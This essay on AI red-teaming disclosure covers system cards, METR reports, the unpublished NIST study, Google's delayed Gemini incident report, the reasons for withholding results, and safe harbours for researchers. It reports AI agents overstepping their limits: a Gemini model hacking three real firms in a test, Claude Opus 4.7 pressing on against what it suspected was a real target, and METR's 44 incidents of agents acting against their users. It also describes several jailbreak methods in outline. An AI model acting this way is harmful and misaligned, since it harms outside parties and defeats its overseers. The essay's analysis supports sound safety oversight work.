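In July 2025 Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, appeared to promise more than OpenAI did. Its reply to the Future of Life Institute included the option to reproduce independent reports without redactions. But the company preferred not to identify the organisations it planned to use, so outsiders could not ask them whether it had kept the promise. Later that year it named one tester, an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It said that it had commissioned no outside tests of its 2026 model before release.

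Companies can also disclose things in a questionnaire that they left out of their own documents. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that it had not mentioned them in its model card (its name for a system card). The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the card would have assumed that the tested and released versions were identical.

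These answers come from the companies, and the institute cannot inspect the contracts behind them.

Publication rules vary even more among bug bounties. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological programmes, Google's bounty for its AI products lets researchers decide when to publish, even if Google has not fixed the flaw or paid for it, but they should give Google notice. They may lose the reward if they publish in a way that puts users in immediate danger. xAI asks participants to keep a finding secret until it closes the report. Its programme covers only conventional security flaws, not harmful model behaviour.

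### From one sentence to a full record

A finding can become public in several forms, and they differ greatly in how much a reader can check.

The shortest form of disclosure is a sentence in a system card saying that outsiders tested the model for a certain danger. If the sentence names the testers, readers can contact them. A developer's summary also gives the main result but usually leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and the testers' doubts. Some system cards contain excerpts that the evaluator wrote or agreed to. An evaluator's own report can explain the method and its weaknesses, though the developer may have removed parts of it. The fullest form is a dataset of the attacks and the model's replies, which other people can analyse.

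One test can produce more than one of these. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a system card, and METR also published a separate report on the model. They differ in several ways:

- OpenAI's card covers a much wider range of tests. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside groups that tested GPT-5 before release, and METR was only one of them. Others looked at biological weapons, hacking, deception and psychosocial harms. METR's report deals with METR's own questions, which were whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself and survive outside human control, or sabotage its developer.
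- METR told readers which kinds of information its report left out.
- OpenAI had the last word on the card's contents, while METR wrote its own report, subject to OpenAI's approval.

The card described METR's work as OpenAI chose to present it. METR's separate report did not cover GPT-5 and biological weapons, but it was most useful for judging how far to trust METR's conclusion, because METR could explain the limits on its own work.

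Many tests never get a report of this kind. In its answers to the questionnaire about GPT-5.5, OpenAI named METR, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute as examples of evaluators that had published independently. METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5, however. OpenAI said METR had limited capacity and had prioritized a longer project on the risks inside AI companies.

### Government institutes

Government evaluators do not always publish their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators preferred to keep their full findings private, and gave as an example "some forms of government testing" by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI also listed the British institute among the evaluators that had published independently, so the institute apparently makes different choices for different tests.

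The developer may also have a say in what becomes public. The British institute was the only outside tester Anthropic named for Claude Opus 4.7. It examined unreleased versions of the model for hacking ability and for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic put a summary of the findings in its system card. The terms it described to the Future of Life Institute, which make no exception for state bodies, let evaluators publish their own reports after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them.

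A government institute may also receive more confidential material than other outsiders do. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI worked with the British institute between May and August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said it had supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. A complete report could show an attacker how to get past the safeguards, so the institute had a reason not to publish everything it learned.

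OpenAI's claim that the institutes prefer secrecy is plausible, but OpenAI is the company they were testing. An institute might stay silent to protect the public, to keep the access that companies voluntarily give it, or to avoid embarrassing its own government, and outsiders cannot tell which. Each institute could make this easier to judge by publishing a list of the models it has tested, when it tested them, and whether it released the results. The list would show how much remains unpublished without revealing any attack methods.

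### The report that NIST did not publish

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. In October 2024, NIST took part in a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST never published the completed report on the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an investigation by the magazine WIRED.

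NIST and Humane Intelligence, a firm that organises public red-teaming, ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 AI researchers attacked four systems: Llama, Meta's downloadable language model; Anote, a platform for building AI models; an avatar generator from Synthesia; and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. Company representatives were present.

The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. They also tested AI 600-1, NIST's framework for the risks of generative AI, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. When a report like this goes unpublished, the public doesn't see feedback on government guidance as well as flaws in commercial products.

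The political explanation comes from people WIRED did not name. Several said the aim was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had already been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected hostility to diversity-related topics. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

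No official has confirmed any of this, and NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment. The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 makes the political explanation more plausible, because it called for removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the same framework. But the plan also called for exercises much like the one in Arlington. It came out months after the report was held back, so it cannot establish the reason, and the complaint about the Biden years suggests that the problem began before the change of president.

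Other documents confirm that the exercise took place, although the official report is still not public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, an October 2025 paper on public red-teaming, gives the exercise's dates and its two aims, which were to find flaws in the models and to try out the NIST framework. The paper describes the government's role only as that of an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

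In November 2025, NIST did publish a report on another part of ARIA, the programme that included the Arlington exercise. The report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for red-teaming and other tests. The applications' tasks included planning meals and discussing television programmes without spoilers. The report's publication is evidence against a general ban on publishing about red-teaming, but it does not explain what happened to the Arlington report.

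### The Gemini disclosure

The best-documented disclosure delay of 2026 involved Google and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks. In May, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular told Google at the end of July. The public found out on 18 September, when Google confirmed the break-ins after questions from The Wall Street Journal, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

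About two months passed before Irregular alerted Google. It did so after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that Irregular had gone back to check its older tests, though nobody has confirmed this. Google then knew for about seven weeks without telling the public.

Others knew in the meantime. Google said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July and that the investigators had contacted those affected. So the people who needed to act immediately were apparently warned, although neither Google nor Irregular said when Google contacted them. Google would not say which companies the model had entered or which version of Gemini was responsible.

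Google said it had not told the public because the model had done no harm. It added that the model had stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real, and one of its security executives said the model had "acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disagreed and said that models were carrying out actual cyberattacks. Whether a harmless incident should be published is partly a matter of judgement, but Google was judging its own model, and outsiders could not object while they did not know about the incident.

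They also could not compare Gemini with other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents in tests that involved Irregular. A News reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting that it had reached a real company, whereas OpenAI's model took its target to be part of the simulation. If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better than Claude, but Google has not published the records that would let anyone check.

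Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI released a new framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour by its models. Some unpublished findings therefore come out because a company changes its policy, without a leak or a question from the press, but outsiders still cannot tell how many remain unpublished.

### The fullest publications

Anthropic's 2022 dataset is the fullest record of a red-teaming campaign among the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied. Because Anthropic released the full set of attacks instead of a selection, outsiders can count how often each kind succeeded, dispute the company's labels, and try the attacks on other models. Stanford University maintains a safety benchmark whose five tests include one named after the dataset, AnthropicRedTeam. The Future of Life Institute used the benchmark's results in its 2026 index.

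The eight models with results in that index scored between 0.89 and 0.99 out of 1 on the test, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Once an attack is published, it becomes less useful for telling models apart, as these high scores show. Developers have had years to study these examples, and attackers have moved on to better methods. The dataset is still valuable as a record of what testers tried and what happened, and as a minimum standard for new models.

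The 2023 DEF CON event was open to the public, but when Feffer and colleagues carried out their survey, its organisers had not yet released specific examples of what the volunteers had found in the companies' models. Even a complete release might not have covered more difficult attacks, because the volunteers had less than an hour each and tended to choose attacks that worked quickly.

METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* is a fuller publication because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve its text. METR could also read the unedited written reasoning of the companies' internal models. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI, rather than one model shortly before its launch, and designed the process to be repeated periodically. The publication date is therefore not tied to a product release, when a company has the most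 to lose from bad news.

METR considers its freedom to publish without the companies' approval a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The report also included some previously unpublished findings from a separate red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, which a staff member there had started.

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this was one reason it let them withdraw without public notice. This dependence also made it less willing to argue over redactions, and it objected only when it thought a passage was fairly important. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

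Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. The lack of comparisons matters more to readers, because customers, investors and regulators may most want to know which of the four companies has the weakest controls. METR probably could not have persuaded all four to take part if it had planned to rank them. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

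## Which reasons for withholding results hold up?

Some reasons for withholding red-teaming results are sound, but most of them justify hiding only part of a finding. A prompt that gets weapons advice out of a model should stay secret while it works, but testers can usually disclose that they found one.

It helps to divide a finding into six layers, which a developer or evaluator can publish separately:

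- that a test took place
- who did it and under what terms, such as payment and the developer's right to review the report
- the method in outline
- the overall result, such as how many attempts succeeded
- the severity
- the exact prompts or procedure

### Attacks that others could reuse

Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and the developer may need weeks to block it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 post *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) describes this worry as the usual argument for limiting the release of red-team data.

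Published attacks can also be used to train a deliberately harmful model. Ganguli and colleagues noted this risk in 2022, when Anthropic was deciding whether to release its crowdworkers' attacks. An independent researcher had recently done something similar, training a model on hateful posts from the forum 4chan and releasing it.

Anthropic published the attacks anyway. The researchers expected the data to help others build safety classifiers and automate red-teaming. Few outsiders could have afforded to collect it, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000 and the whole project at least ten times as much. Ganguli and colleagues also described a successful attack that was missing from the dataset, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character, and readers could understand this weakness without a collection of working prompts.

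There is a good case for withholding the exact wording of a dangerous attack that still works, but a weak one for withholding a prompt that produces only insults, or an attack's success rate, since attackers already know that jailbreaks exist.

### Biological and cyber details

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, set out the case for secrecy about biological tests in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* distinguishes information hazards, which are knowledge that helps someone cause harm, from attention hazards, which arise when a report draws malicious people to a possibility they might otherwise have overlooked.

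The strongest reason for withholding results is that they can contain information that remains dangerous after the model is fixed. A developer can block a jailbreak, but instructions for making a pathogen are just as useful to someone who gets them from another model or a published report.

Experts still need enough detail to judge the test. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an analyst who studied the biological tests OpenAI published for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already give many details to national institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods.

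In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check evidence that must stay secret. The developer leaves the hazardous details out of its public report but gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes the third party's statement about them. This depends on the third party being willing to contradict the developer, which is harder if it relies on the developer for access.

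According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is reasonable protection against attackers, but it leaves the public with the least detail about the most dangerous models, for which outside checks matter most. A developer could also call a finding hazardous when it is mainly embarrassing.

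### Test questions that models could learn

A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well from memory, so its score no longer measures its ability. The Canadian AI Safety Institute considers this problem, called contamination, hard to prevent once questions are public, even if evaluators add "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that make a leaked test easier to detect. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large part of a test.

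Evaluators who keep some test questions hidden can still publish the rest, along with the model's scores on both sets. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably learned the public ones. Evaluators can also explain how they wrote and checked the hidden questions, and give invented examples.

The risk of contamination gives evaluators grounds to keep their tests from developers too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current external testing methods protect evaluators' private material particularly poorly. A developer cannot credibly cite contamination to stop an evaluator from publishing the evaluator's own questions.

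Contamination is also less of a concern for one-off attacks than for tests that evaluators reuse, because developers are supposed to train models to resist the attacks that red teamers find. But a model may learn to refuse the published wording and still comply with a slight variation, so later testers need new attacks.

### Trade secrets and unreleased products

A rival could save time and money by learning how a developer trained its model, and developers will show outsiders less if they expect leaks. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and wants developers to protect training data and the model's parameters.

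A model's behavior under attack usually reveals little about how the developer built it. One exception is long extracts from the model's written reasoning, which a rival might use to train its own model. But the developer can remove such material and still publish the number of failures.

A developer can also legitimately keep the existence of an unreleased product secret, but only until launch. If the developer uses a model internally and never launches it, the secrecy needs some other end date.

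Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests that each company publish its redaction policy in advance. Ideally, the policy would permit redacting only very dangerous information and important intellectual property that has little to do with risk. The company would clearly mark any redaction that made the level of risk harder to judge. Readers could then see when a company redacted more than its policy allowed.

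### Lawsuits, bad press and investors

Developers rarely cite their reputation as a reason for secrecy, but Ganguli and colleagues were an exception. Their list of arguments against releasing the attacks included the possibility that people would pick out the nastiest examples, "thus causing us negative press". They also wrote that most organisations that red-team have "strong counter-incentives" to sharing what they find. Outsiders have mostly inferred that lawsuits and investors also play a part. The inference is reasonable, because a record of a known flaw could help someone who later sues over it and could lower the price investors will pay for shares.

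Publishing faults can unfairly hurt a company's reputation, because a developer that looks hard for them can seem more dangerous than a rival that barely tests. But hiding the faults is a poor remedy. Publishing the total number of attempts would put the worst examples in context, and applying the same rules to rivals would make the comparison fairer.

The people whose reaction a developer fears are often the ones who need the information. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years, which exposed many patients to cardiovascular risk. The case shows why a company's legal exposure is a bad reason to withhold information about a risk from the people who bear it, though it isn't evidence that AI developers have done anything comparable. At most, a developer can fairly ask for a few days to correct factual errors.

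### Political conflict

No government has publicly defended withholding a red-teaming report to avoid a political dispute, and the political explanation for NIST's unpublished report comes from unnamed people. The best argument for such withholding would be that a government institute that embarrasses ministers or companies might lose its budget or the access to models that companies voluntarily give it, and could then find fewer flaws.

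But secrecy can cause political conflict as well as avoid it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the White House for keeping its evaluations of AI models secret. It argues that people may suspect that a company won approval through cronyism or that the evaluators ignored a serious flaw. Similar doubts arise when the government judges a model unsafe, as with its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Cato accepts that officials should withhold details that could aid a cyberattack.

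Governments also have to decide what to tell one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Governments can justify such limits on grounds of national security, but not to spare a minister embarrassment.

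### Which layers each reason covers

The table shows what each reason can justify withholding, and for how long. A "deadline" is a date set in advance, after which publication goes ahead even if the developer has not fixed the problem.

| Reason | That a test took place | Tester and terms | Method in outline | Overall result | Severity | Exact prompts or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others could reuse the attack | No | No | Only if the outline is enough to copy it | No | No | Until fixed or a deadline |
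| Details could help someone make a weapon or hack a system | No | No | In part | Until fixed or a deadline | Until fixed or a deadline | Yes, with no end date |
| Models could train on the test | No | No | No | No | No | While the test is in use |
| Trade secrets | No | No | In part | No | No | In part |
| Unreleased product | Until launch or a deadline | Until launch or a deadline | Until launch or a deadline | Until launch or a deadline | Until launch or a deadline | Until launch or a deadline |
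| Lawsuits, bad press or investors | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Political conflict | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The most debatable entries concern the result and severity of biological and cyber findings. Attackers who learn that a named model has a severe, unfixed flaw know where to look, even if the method is withheld. But if developers could withhold these details until the flaw was completely fixed, a developer that never fixed it could withhold them forever. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a preset time, and gives 12 months as an example. Twelve months is a long time in AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

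### An invented biological finding

Suppose a nonprofit tests an unreleased model in March 2027. In 12 of 40 conversations, the nonprofit's biologists get the model to solve a problem that would normally stop an amateur from producing a dangerous pathogen. They rate the finding as severe. The developer plans to launch the model in May.

In March, the developer can ask the nonprofit to keep all six layers from the public, because the model is still a commercial secret. The developer and a government institute with expertise in biology should get the full record at once.

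The developer then adds a filter, and the biologists succeed in only one of 40 new attempts. At launch, the nonprofit can publish most of the finding. It can name itself and the terms it worked under, and explain that biologists used long conversations to seek help with work on a pathogen. It can report that the severe failure occurred in 30% of attempts before the filter and 2.5% afterwards. Because each test had only 40 attempts, readers also need the plausible ranges for the true rates, which are about 18% to 45% before the filter and under 1% to 13% afterwards.

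The nonprofit leaves out the name of the pathogen, the problem that the model solved, and the conversations. The institute, which has seen all of this, adds a statement on whether the evidence supports the severity rating. If the filter proves reliable, the nonprofit might later describe how the biologists got the model to help, but the biology should stay secret indefinitely.

The choice is harder if the developer launches without a fix. According to the table, the developer can withhold the result and its severity until a deadline, but not the fact that the nonprofit ran a biological test. Readers would then know that a result existed and when to expect it. A worry that "12 of 40" would frighten investors would not justify more secrecy, even if the developer were raising money in May.

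### How computer security handles the same problem

Computer security has a standard procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for flaws that are dangerous both to publish and to hide. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, who confirms it and prepares a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. They then publish the flaw along with the fix so that users know to install it. If the maker does nothing, the finder can publish after a deadline.

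The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find flaws communicate with the makers, normally gives a maker 45 days before publishing a flaw. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, gives 90. If the maker fixes the flaw within that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. It allows much less time when attackers are already using the flaw.

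In 2025, Project Zero also began trying out early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected product and the deadline but gives no technical details. AI evaluators could also announce that a finding exists long before they publish the procedure.

### Where AI flaws differ

A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of slightly altered images that a classifier misidentifies, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on a defence. A developer may be able to block one jailbreak without removing the general weakness behind it.

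A few flaws in computer security have no general fix. One is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. The industry blocks the known Spectre attacks where it can and makes new ones harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and recording each attack that exploits it as a separate vulnerability. Evaluators could then publish the class early, so that customers don't rely on a defence that doesn't exist, and withhold particular attacks until developers have blocked them.

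One attack may also work on models from several developers. If one developer publishes its fix alone, people may learn the attack from it and use it on the other models. The finder therefore has to warn every affected company, but an NDA with one of them may forbid this. Models that anyone can download are a harder case, because the developer cannot force people to replace their copies. Sinha and colleagues expect such cases to need longer deadlines and involve more parties.

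An AI flaw can also be hard to reproduce, because models answer inconsistently and the developer may update the model while the finder is still writing the report. The finder should record the model version, settings, date and number of attempts. The developer should keep the tested checkpoint at least until both agree on what happened. Otherwise, if the flaw doesn't appear in a retest, neither can tell whether it was fixed or just didn't show up by chance.

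### Proposals for selective disclosure

Companies, independent researchers and governments have all proposed giving some audiences more detail than others. The Frontier Model Forum divides information from biological tests, including red-teaming, into three tiers. The public gets the research question, a general account of the method, the testers' expertise, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, which can include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get detailed methods and results. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets go only to those who need them to manage the risk.

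McCaslin and colleagues offer a more detailed checklist, developed with advice from 23 experts. Two of the authors work at METR. Developers would state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how uncertain the results are, and how much time they had to interpret them before release. They would also describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean, which would let a dissenting evaluator's view reach the public. The checklist covers standardised chemical and biological tests, but its authors think many of the same considerations apply to red-teaming.

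The governments' forum began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance expressly excludes red-teaming.

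The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post fills part of the gap, though it is one member's contribution to the network's series and the other governments have not necessarily agreed to it. The institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they safely can, including their purpose, methods, the model's settings, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. It wants them to withhold hazardous datasets, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that models might train on. Evaluators could share the attack methods securely with developers and trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and give the public a general description.

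The Canadian institute and the Frontier Model Forum would withhold much of the same material, but they differ on doubtful cases. The institute treats openness as the default and asks evaluators to think carefully about what to remove. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. An evaluator who was unsure whether a finding was safe to publish would probably publish more under the institute's approach. Neither proposal settles who decides when the evaluator and the developer disagree.

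METR wants companies to share information about incidents as well as about planned tests. Its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies should record all such incidents and investigate the worst, and that independent researchers should lead those investigations or review them in depth. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

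METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. After its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR called for clearer disclosure standards, which would have to specify how much the public sees beyond those facts.

### Would developers test less?

A duty to publish could discourage developers from looking for faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that an optional test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the developer $20 million, but publishing it would cost $30 million in lost sales. If the developer can keep the result secret, the test is worth $3 million on average. If it has to publish, it loses $3 million on average and would do better to skip the test.

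This argument assumes that the developer can choose not to test and that nobody will notice. A rule requiring the test removes that choice. If developers must list the dangers they did not test for, they gain less from ignorance, because customers and regulators can see what was left out. They also gain less if users are likely to discover the flaw after release.

The available evidence is indirect. The objection draws support from the "strong counter-incentives" that Ganguli and colleagues described, and from the Hugging Face investigators' worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders. But Anthropic kept commissioning outside tests after it published its attacks, and it kept working with METR after METR's critical review. Anthropic accepted this scrutiny voluntarily, though, and a less willing company might respond differently to a legal duty.

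The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot took part without a veto over the public report, which suggests that some developers will accept publication if they can protect their secrets. But the companies could also withdraw unnoticed, so the pilot cannot show how many would have joined without that option.

McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine's standards for reporting clinical trials as a model for AI. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Drug companies cannot avoid those standards by skipping trials, because regulators require trials before they approve a drug. Most AI red-teaming is voluntary, so a duty to publish might lead developers to do less of it.

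Researchers could test whether a duty to publish discourages testing by counting how many tests developers run, and on which dangers, before and after the duty takes effect. They would need to compare these developers with others the duty does not cover, since testing may increase anyway as models become more capable. Until someone does this, the safest duties to introduce are probably those that give developers little reason to avoid finding flaws, such as publishing a list of completed tests and releasing the details after there has been time for a fix. Reporting at regular intervals would also help, because reporting at each launch would add work when testers have the least time.

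## Can researchers test AI systems without the developer's permission?

A developer that tests less will still face some scrutiny, because anyone can attack a model once it is publicly available. Uninvited researchers sign no NDA and do not have to worry about being invited back. But most leading AI companies' terms of service forbid much of this testing, so the researchers risk losing their accounts and, less probably, being sued.

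### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty for testing without permission is a closed account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar work in their terms, which also let them close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved.

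The paper describes only one case. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who try to violate intellectual property rights may face legal action or a permanent ban.

Enforcement varies between companies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study of jailbreaks that excluded Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, from its main experiment. Ernie worked best in Chinese, and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. The researchers attacked models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

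Nobody knows how much research these rules prevent. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues report that other red teamers told them informally that some choose milder topics, or test text rather than images, to avoid provoking a company. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. In a talk about the paper, a co-author added that researchers also worry about hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies.

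Lawsuits are a more remote danger. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, a company can sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count as either. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing a red teamer under this law. Their closest example is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by The New York Times, in which OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence.

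The same law carries criminal penalties. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research. But its policy defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a test for racist answers, and the policy does not prevent a company from suing. Some red-teaming may be a crime whatever its purpose. In certain places, it can be illegal to knowingly prompt an image generator for prohibited pictures, even with the developer's permission.

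### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can exempt particular uses. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, which includes looking for bias and harmful outputs. An exemption for security research already existed, but they doubted that it covered this work.

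The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing. It considered the research valuable and unlikely to infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was probably not what stood in the researchers' way. It examined three obstacles they had named:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with valid details. Most district courts that have considered the question do not treat this as circumvention. Breaking into the login system would be different.
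- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who responds by spacing out the requests is mostly complying with the limit.
- **Guardrails.** A jailbreak prompt goes through the same filters as any other prompt and leaves them intact. The filters also let through an almost endless variety of requests, so they do not lock anyone out of a copyrighted work.

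The U.S. Copyright Office decided that the real obstacle was developers' control over their own services, which an exemption from section 1201 could not change. It also found no specific example of research abandoned for fear of section 1201. The Librarian of Congress adopted all of its recommendations, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

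The Center for Cybersecurity Policy supported the exemption, and its *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the Office has now stated that common red-teaming techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. A developer that sued over a jailbreak would have to explain why the Office was wrong. But the Office's view does not bind courts. The Office also called the record it relied on thin and said it was not approving the researchers' conduct.

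Government agencies did not fully agree on the exemption. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, supported it. The agency thought that a jailbreak could break the law if it extracted a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer places before the user's text.

The next round is under way. In October 2026 the Office announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions for which it had received renewal petitions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The one left out covers the repair of medical devices, so the security-research exemption should last until 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but its overview names only a few of their subjects and does not mention AI research. Supporters' evidence is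 due by 7 December 2026 and opponents' by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

A new exemption for AI research would probably help less than its supporters hope. In 2024 the US Copyright Office warned that granting one could wrongly suggest that all other AI research was illegal. It also had "significant reservations" about exempting tests on servers that researchers have no legal right to use. Even with an exemption, developers could still close researchers' accounts.

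### Two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers remove both risks by making two promises. Both promises would cover research into any flaw in a released model, including outputs that the developer's usage policy forbids.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for disclosing flaws. The developer treats their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the developer states that the research was done in good faith.

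In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer tries not to suspend or restrict the accounts of good-faith researchers. Someone has to decide who qualifies, and the authors do not want this to be the company alone. They suggest two methods:

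- **Review beforehand.** A university, nonprofit or public body approves researchers and gives them access through its own account with the developer. The developer can trace any misuse to that organisation, which is responsible for it. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a go-between in a similar way for research on its social media data.
- **Review afterwards.** A suspended researcher can appeal through a process with published criteria, ideally with independent reviewers. If the research was in good faith, the developer restores the account.

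Advance review gives researchers more certainty, but the developer can still choose intermediaries it expects to be undemanding. An appeal needs less preparation and is open to people without university backing, though a researcher may lose weeks of work before it succeeds.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies had legal safe harbours, but most covered only conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers could not count on protection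 if they published an embarrassing result.

In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that many leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but had since kept the promise unevenly.

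### Would a safe harbour protect malicious users?

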